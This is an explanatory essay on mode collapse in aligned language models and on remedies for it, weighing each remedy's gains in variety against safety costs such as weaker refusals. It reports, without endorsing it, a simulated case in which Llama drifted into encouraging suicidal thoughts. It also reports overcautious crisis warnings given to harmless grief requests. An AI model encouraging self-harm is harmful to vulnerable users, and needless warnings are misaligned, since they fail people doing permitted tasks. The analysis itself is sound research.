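| Facts about grief | Always accurate, though the choice of facts can vary |
| Tone | Can be plain, gentle or quietly warm |
| Advice | Can be a bereavement group, a talk with a friend, a small daily task, or none yet |

Researchers should score safety content and tone separately, because a single diversity score for the whole reply would hide which of them varies. If 97 of 100 replies contained the crisis information, an embedding score would barely reflect the three that left it out, though those would be the most serious failures. In a good set of ten replies, all would contain the crisis information, so its presence would have an entropy of zero. If four of those replies were plain, three gentle and three quietly warm, tone would have an entropy of 1.57 bits, equivalent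 to about three equally common tones.

Some assistants come close to the reverse. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that models' supportive replies mostly follow one template, although they could safely vary. In conversations that Lu and colleagues simulated, Llama's behavior varied where it should have stayed constant, and it drifted into encouraging suicidal thoughts.

The fixed parts should depend on signs of risk, not just on the subject of death. Someone who writes "My grandmother died last spring and I'm working on her eulogy" probably needs help with the eulogy, and a crisis number could seem careless. An assistant that gave the same warning to this person and to someone who showed signs of risk would make a milder form of the mistake Liu and colleagues describe, in which a model treats a harmless request as dangerous because it resembles a dangerous one.

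An assistant can vary its tone and advice to suit the user, but it should not choose them at random. Dhingra notes that conversations should differ between users but feel consistent to each one. A person who writes two flat sentences may want a short reply, while one who writes a page of memories of a brother may want to be asked about him. Switching suddenly from quiet sympathy to brisk advice halfway through a conversation could upset the user, even if either would have been a good way to begin. When the message gives no hint of what would help, the assistant can ask.

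## Can variety be restored without giving up safety?

Some remedies for mode collapse change how a program draws answers from a finished model, and others change the training. Either kind could bring back bad advice along with a wider range of condolences, because post-training makes harmful replies rare in much the same way that it makes unusual good ones rare.

### Raising the temperature

The simplest remedy is a higher sampling temperature, but it recovers little variety before the text becomes incoherent. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the first words of a reply commit it to sympathy 98% of the time and to a joke 2% of the time. At T = 1.4, the split becomes 94 to 6. Suppose also that at a later point in the reply, one word is clearly right and has 99.9% of the probability, while 10,000 nonsensical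 tokens share the other 0.1%. At the same temperature, the share of those tokens rises to about 9%, so a reply with 100 such points would contain about nine nonsensical tokens.

Real distributions are less regular, but Slocum and colleagues give an example of the same effect. They asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, and in both printed examples the doctor was called Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4, one story had a Dr. Amari, and another turned into non-words and scraps of code. Above about 1.5, the replies were nearly always nonsensical.

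Raising the temperature also adds randomness where it isn't needed. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) describes post-training as sharply concentrating probability in the early part of a reply, where a condolence becomes sympathetic, practical or funny. A higher temperature applies equally to every later word. Samplers such as min-p prevent much of the nonsense this can produce, but even at a temperature of 2 they made the replies that Jiang and colleagues collected only modestly less similar.

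The effect on safety is less clear. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models at six temperatures, combined with different degrees of compression. Their highest temperature was 1.0, while most attempts to add variety use temperatures of 1.0 or higher.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who proposed the typicality-bias explanation, change the request instead. They call their prompt Verbalized Sampling, and a short version is "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". In the full version, the developer instructs the model, before the user's request, to "generate a set of five possible responses", to give each one a text and a numeric probability, and to "sample at random from the full distribution". In a variant, the developer requests unusual answers,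 each with a probability below 0.10. Lowering this limit makes the answers more varied.

If typicality bias causes collapse, the prompt works by changing what a typical response looks like. A collapsed model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke. When asked for five, it gives the most typical list of five, and people rarely repeat a joke within a list. Asking for probabilities should bring the answers even closer to the distribution the model learned in pre-training. As a check, the researchers asked for US states with their probabilities. Claude 4 Sonnet's figures were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text, while direct requests kept producing California and Texas.

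However, the prompt's success is only weak evidence that typicality bias causes collapse, because we would expect the same result from any cause that left the base model's knowledge in place.

The main tests covered poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts per task and 30 answers per prompt. The table averages the published scores of the nine or ten models tested on each task. Diversity is based on embedding distance, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged quality. Both scores are percentages.

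| Task and score | Direct request | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, diversity | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Poems, quality | 61.9 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
| Stories, diversity | 22.3 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Stories, quality | 59.7 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| Jokes, diversity | 30.0 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Jokes, quality | 84.0 | 83.9 | 82.8 |

Verbalized Sampling made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did, while quality fell by about three points for stories and by less for the other tasks. Asking for a list without probabilities produced 59% to 85% of the gain in diversity. In human ratings of stories, however, most of the gain came from adding the probabilities. On a scale from 1 to 4, raters scored the variety of stories at 2.74 for direct requests, 2.76 for lists and 3.06 for Verbalized Sampling.

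*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling had no overall advantage over a prompt that asks for all possible answers. On a set of simple questions, GPT-4o reached 93% coverage within 100 answers using that prompt, compared with 78% using the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92% and 89%.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also report that stronger models benefit more, with diversity gains 1.5 to 2 times as large for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as for their smaller versions. This is true of poems, but on stories and jokes both larger models gained slightly less than the smaller ones with the standard prompt. A test on a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model is more relevant to repairing collapse. After DPO, directly requested poems had 24% of the base model's diversity, while verbalized ones had 67%.

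Verbalized Sampling has the best direct evidence on safety. Researchers gave six models 353 harmful requests from the StrongReject benchmark. The models refused 98.2% of the time when asked directly and 97.5% of the time with Verbalized Sampling, a difference smaller than the variation between models. The refusals also became more varied, so the result is close to the ideal of keeping safety constant while varying tone. When asked about starting a forest fire, for example, some responses simply declined, some warned of the danger and some appealed to the user's conscience.

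An average refusal rate does not show how often a user who receives five answers will get at least one harmful one. If each answer failed independently 2.5% of the time, about 12% of five-answer sets would contain a failure. Failures probably cluster on the same requests, so the true figure should be lower. The benchmark's explicit requests for harmful help are also easier to recognize than an ambiguous message from someone in distress.

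### Letting the base model write part of the reply

Another option is to use the base model, which still has the variety that post-training removed. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) first compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 8B. Ten replies from the base model contained 8.13 distinct answers on average, 3.15 times as many as the aligned model's 2.58. A reward model scored the aligned model's replies 7.62 for quality and the base model's 1.28. The quality ratio, 5.95, means less than the diversity ratio because a reward model's scores have no natural zero.

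Their method, BACo, runs a base model and an aligned model together and chooses which one writes each token. In the best version, the aligned model writes whenever its most likely next token is punctuation or formatting. Otherwise, the choice depends on the probability of the base model's top choice. If it is below a set threshold, the base model writes. If not, the aligned model does. A reply to "I failed my exam" could plausibly start with many different words, so the base model may write the first one. Once the sentence has only one natural continuation, the aligned model writes it. Raising the threshold makes the base model write more of the text.

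Wang and colleagues report that BACo improved diversity and quality jointly by 21.3% over the best competing methods that need no training. Four expert annotators found its answers more diverse than the aligned model's for 79% of NoveltyBench prompts and 64% of real user requests, though their agreement about diversity was modest. They also rated the quality of BACo's answers higher on NoveltyBench, at 4.04 out of 5 against 2.83, although a reward model had scored the two almost equally. Choosing between the models at random also produced varied wording but did badly on measures of meaning. Combining two aligned models added almost nothing.

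BACo's safety is untested. The researchers warn that more diversity could amplify harmful output, recommend a content filter and say that the method is not meant for safety-critical uses. The design is also a concern because the base model contributes most at the start of a reply, where refusals often begin, and it has not been trained to refuse. If a user writes about suicide, the base model could therefore steer the reply toward content that the aligned model would not have produced.

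Two later methods try to get similar benefits from a single model. *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) teaches an aligned model to mark stretches of text in which it writes more like a base model. Annotators found the results more creative than the ordinary model's in 70.3% of cases. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) trains a base model further on fiction, then restores its ability to follow instructions by adding the difference in weights between the original base and aligned models, scaled by a factor between 0 and 1. Since this difference contains everything post-training taught, a low factor would presumably weaken refusals along with the habits that make stories alike.

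### Rewarding rare good answers

Changing the training could make variety the default, without the need for a special prompt. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO formula but changes the pairs of replies used for training. For each prompt, the model writes many replies and a reward model scores them. Ordinary DPO contrasts the highest-scoring reply with the lowest. The paper's method, DivPO, contrasts the most unusual of the high-scoring replies with the most common of the low-scoring ones. Suppose nine of the ten best replies to "I failed my exam" are sympathetic paragraphs and the tenth asks what happened. DPO would most likely teach the model to prefer sympathy, while DivPO would choose the question as the preferred reply.

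Published gains in variety need to be read carefully. In one test, a Llama model was asked for 10,000 random people, each with a name, a city and an occupation. On average, 54% of the attributes were unique after DivPO training, compared with 8.5% after ordinary DPO under the same conditions. The "45.6% more diverse" in the DivPO paper's abstract is the difference in percentage points. The share of unique attributes was more than six times as high with DivPO.

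The abstract also reports a 74.6% increase in story diversity, but in that task the model only listed five words for a story, and quality fell by 6.4%. When an ordinary Llama model turned the lists into full paragraphs, those based on DivPO's words contained 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's, with a quality score about 2% lower. These gains are in vocabulary and could occur without any change in plot or mood.

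Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, keep all the pairs but give some of them more weight. If m is the usual DPO margin, which measures how much more strongly the model favors the preferred reply than the reference model does, their loss for a pair is

L = −δ · log σ(m)

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula and δ is the preferred reply's deviation, or how much it differs from other replies to the same prompt. A good joke with three times the deviation of a sympathetic paragraph therefore counts three times as much. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range*, diversity rose by 23% and quality fell by 5%. Given the line "Why are you shaking, my love? You're king now", GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous new rulers, while the retrained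 Llama model's stories included one about bear princes and one set underwater.

A third approach scores replies as a set. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses determinantal point processes, which favor sets of replies whose embeddings point in different directions. For two replies with similarity s, the basic diversity score is 1 − s², so it rises from about 0.10 at a similarity of 0.95 to 0.51 at a similarity of 0.7.

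All three methods rely on a measure of quality to keep bad replies out. That measure could fail on emotional tasks. If a reward model scores a dismissive reply to someone at risk too highly, DivPO could select that reply because it is rare. The experiments on personas and stories do not test for this.

### Changing the objective

Slocum and colleagues change the KL penalty itself. The penalty does two jobs: it keeps the model close to the reference model and it rewards entropy. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each job its own weight:

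J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the entropy of the model's replies, and H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, −Σ π(y) · log π_ref(y), which is large when the model gives replies that the reference model finds unlikely. (This α is unrelated to the weight of typicality bias.) Setting α equal to β gives back ordinary RLHF. The optimum is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α)

With two possible replies, the model now raises the raters' odds to the power 1/α instead of 1/β, so a developer can increase variety without tying the model more closely to the reference model. In the earlier example, the reference model gives sympathy 99 times for every time it gives advice, while 70% of raters prefer advice. Ordinary RLHF with β = 0.1 gives advice about 98% of the time. Setting α = 1 with the same β lowers that to about 60%, much closer to the raters' 70%.

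The same change weakens the protection against harmful replies. Suppose 60% of raters prefer sympathy to advice, 95% prefer a safe reply to a harmful one, and the reference model is equally likely to produce either reply in each pair.

| α | Advice (40% of raters) | Harmful reply (5% of raters) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7% | about 1 in 6 trillion |
| 0.2 | 12% | about 1 in 2.5 million |
| 0.5 | 31% | about 1 in 360 |
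| 1 | 40% | 1 in 20 |

Representing raters in proportion to their numbers would be fair for condolences but would produce far too many harmful replies. A value around 0.2 restores the minority's preferred condolence some of the time and keeps the harmful reply very rare, but only because these invented raters agree much more about harm than about tone. The raters in the study by Ali and colleagues often disagreed about toxicity too, which would leave less room for this compromise.

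In practice, Slocum and colleagues also got the best results between ordinary RLHF and proportional representation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and paired three measures of diversity with three of quality. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than ordinary temperature in all nine combinations, and beat every sampling method in six. It acts like a temperature applied to whole replies instead of single tokens, so it preserves their ranking, and a coherent reply that was more likely than a garbled one stays more likely. This alone does not guarantee coherence, because garbled replies vastly outnumber coherent ones, but the text never became mostly nonsense, even at very high settings. The training data included ratings of harmlessness, but the main experiments did not measure refusals.

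GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards so that good answers become equally likely. From the ratio between two replies at the RLHF optimum, a and b have the same probability when

r(a) − r(b) = β · [log π_ref(b) − log π_ref(a)]

A less likely reply therefore needs a bonus that cancels its disadvantage in the reference model. If sympathy, a question and reassurance are all good replies, with starting probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, then at β = 0.1 bonuses of 0, 0.05 and 0.09 give each a probability of one third. GX-Chen and colleagues report that the method improves both diversity and performance in language models and in models that generate molecules, with either forward or reverse KL.

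The adjustment is harder to apply to long replies. It makes individual texts equally likely, so a kind of reply with many possible wordings would still dominate. The bonus is also larger for less probable texts. If one condolence has a log-probability 50 units lower than another, perhaps just because it is longer, its bonus at β = 0.1 is 5, which could be larger than any real difference in quality. As with DivPO, safety depends largely on whether the test for a good answer excludes harmful ones.

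### Learning the spread of human answers

Developers can train a model on many people's answers to the same question instead of rewarding variety. The usual loss for imitation is the negative log of the probability that the model gave the observed answer. If 60% of people choose sympathy and 40% choose advice, and the model gives sympathy with probability q, the average loss is −0.6 · log q − 0.4 · log(1 − q). This is lowest when q is exactly 0.6. A model that gives sympathy 98% of the time has more than twice the minimum loss. The objective therefore penalizes collapse directly, provided the data contains the full range of answers and not just the majority's.

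*Spectrum Tuning* (2025), by Sorensen and colleagues, applies this idea to many tasks at once, so that a model learns to match a new distribution from the instructions and examples in its prompt. The researchers tested it on tasks from data sources not used in training. In 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons, the retrained model gave the actual answers a higher probability than the base model did, and it tied in the other. Its accuracy matched the base model's in ten comparisons, was higher in three and was lower in two. With free-text answers, it matched the base model in 28 of 33 comparisons. Its probabilities were better calibrated than those of both the base and instruction-tuned models in 9 of 15 comparisons, while the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Qwen were less well calibrated than their base models every time.

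The method therefore mostly restores an ability that the base model already had. This is still useful, since base models are poor at following instructions. But it would not remove any narrowing that begins in pre-training, and Olmo 3's rigid treatment of emotions seems to begin there. Training on labels from the task itself can do more, as it did for RoBERTa on GoEmotions.

Training a model to match the distribution of human responses also teaches it human faults. If some people in the data mock a student who failed, a model that matches the distribution perfectly will sometimes do so too. This kind of training suits judgments, such as whether an email sounds angry, better than it suits the assistant's own replies.

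### Is the added variety emotional, and is it human?

Few of these remedies have been tested with measures of emotion, and the results conflict. Wang and colleagues measured how much stories varied in arousal, or emotional intensity, and in the turning points of their plots. At similar quality, BACo's stories varied more in both than the aligned model's. However, the quality score measured how predictable the text was to the aligned model, and such a score may favor typical stories.

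*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, an ICML workshop paper, is less encouraging. It finds that the emotional arcs and openings of stories still collapse in a model trained with diversity-preserving methods. Other researchers had judged such methods by wording and embedding distance. A model can evidently learn to vary characters and settings while giving every story the same emotional arc. BACo may do better because it takes words from a model that never lost the other arcs, but the two papers use different measures, so this is a guess.

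The best comparison with human behavior comes from a simulation by Zhang, Yu and colleagues. In the original experiment, one person tried to persuade another to donate to Save the Children. In the simulation, models played the person being persuaded. Verbalized Sampling produced several possible replies at each turn, and a program chose one. The first score below is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of human and simulated donations. The second is the average error per conversation. Lower is better for both.

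| Method | Gap in overall distribution | Error per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.390 | 0.649 |
| Plain list | 0.287 | 0.638 |
| Verbalized Sampling, random choice | 0.198 | 0.625 |
| Small Llama model trained on human dialogues | 0.119 | 0.608 |

Verbalized Sampling made the simulated donors as a group much more like real ones, including some who resisted or changed their minds. It cut the gap between the simulated and real distributions of donations by about half, but reduced the error for individual conversations by only 4%. Much of the added variety was therefore in the wrong conversations. Even the model trained on human dialogues was only slightly better at predicting individual donations, so the personas may not contain enough information to predict them well.

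This difference matters more than the total spread for an assistant, because an assistant should suit its tone to the user. An assistant that was blunt with every tenth user would vary its tone as much as people do, but without judging when bluntness is appropriate. Random variety is more useful when the user sees all the options, such as when a writer asks for five endings to a story or a mourner asks for several ways to begin a eulogy.

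### Limiting where variety applies

Some newer methods make variety adjustable. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to give distinct answers in response to different mode tokens, which act like labeled switches. *PRISM* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for rarely letting users steer diversity on demand, and offers a control for choosing among several good kinds of answer. With such a control, a developer could ask for variety in a story and turn it off when a message shows signs of risk. The model would then need to recognize those signs, which are often ambiguous.

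Another option is to generate varied replies and check each one before sending it. Suppose 3% of replies to a message about suicide leave out crisis information, and a checker catches 95% of these. Only about 0.15% of replies would then reach users without that information, and the tone of the rest could vary as much as before. But a checker can also reduce variety. If it was trained on the same cautious examples as the assistant, it may reject a plain or humorous reply that contains all the necessary information. Developers would need to measure how much variety in tone remains after the check and how many unsafe replies it stops.
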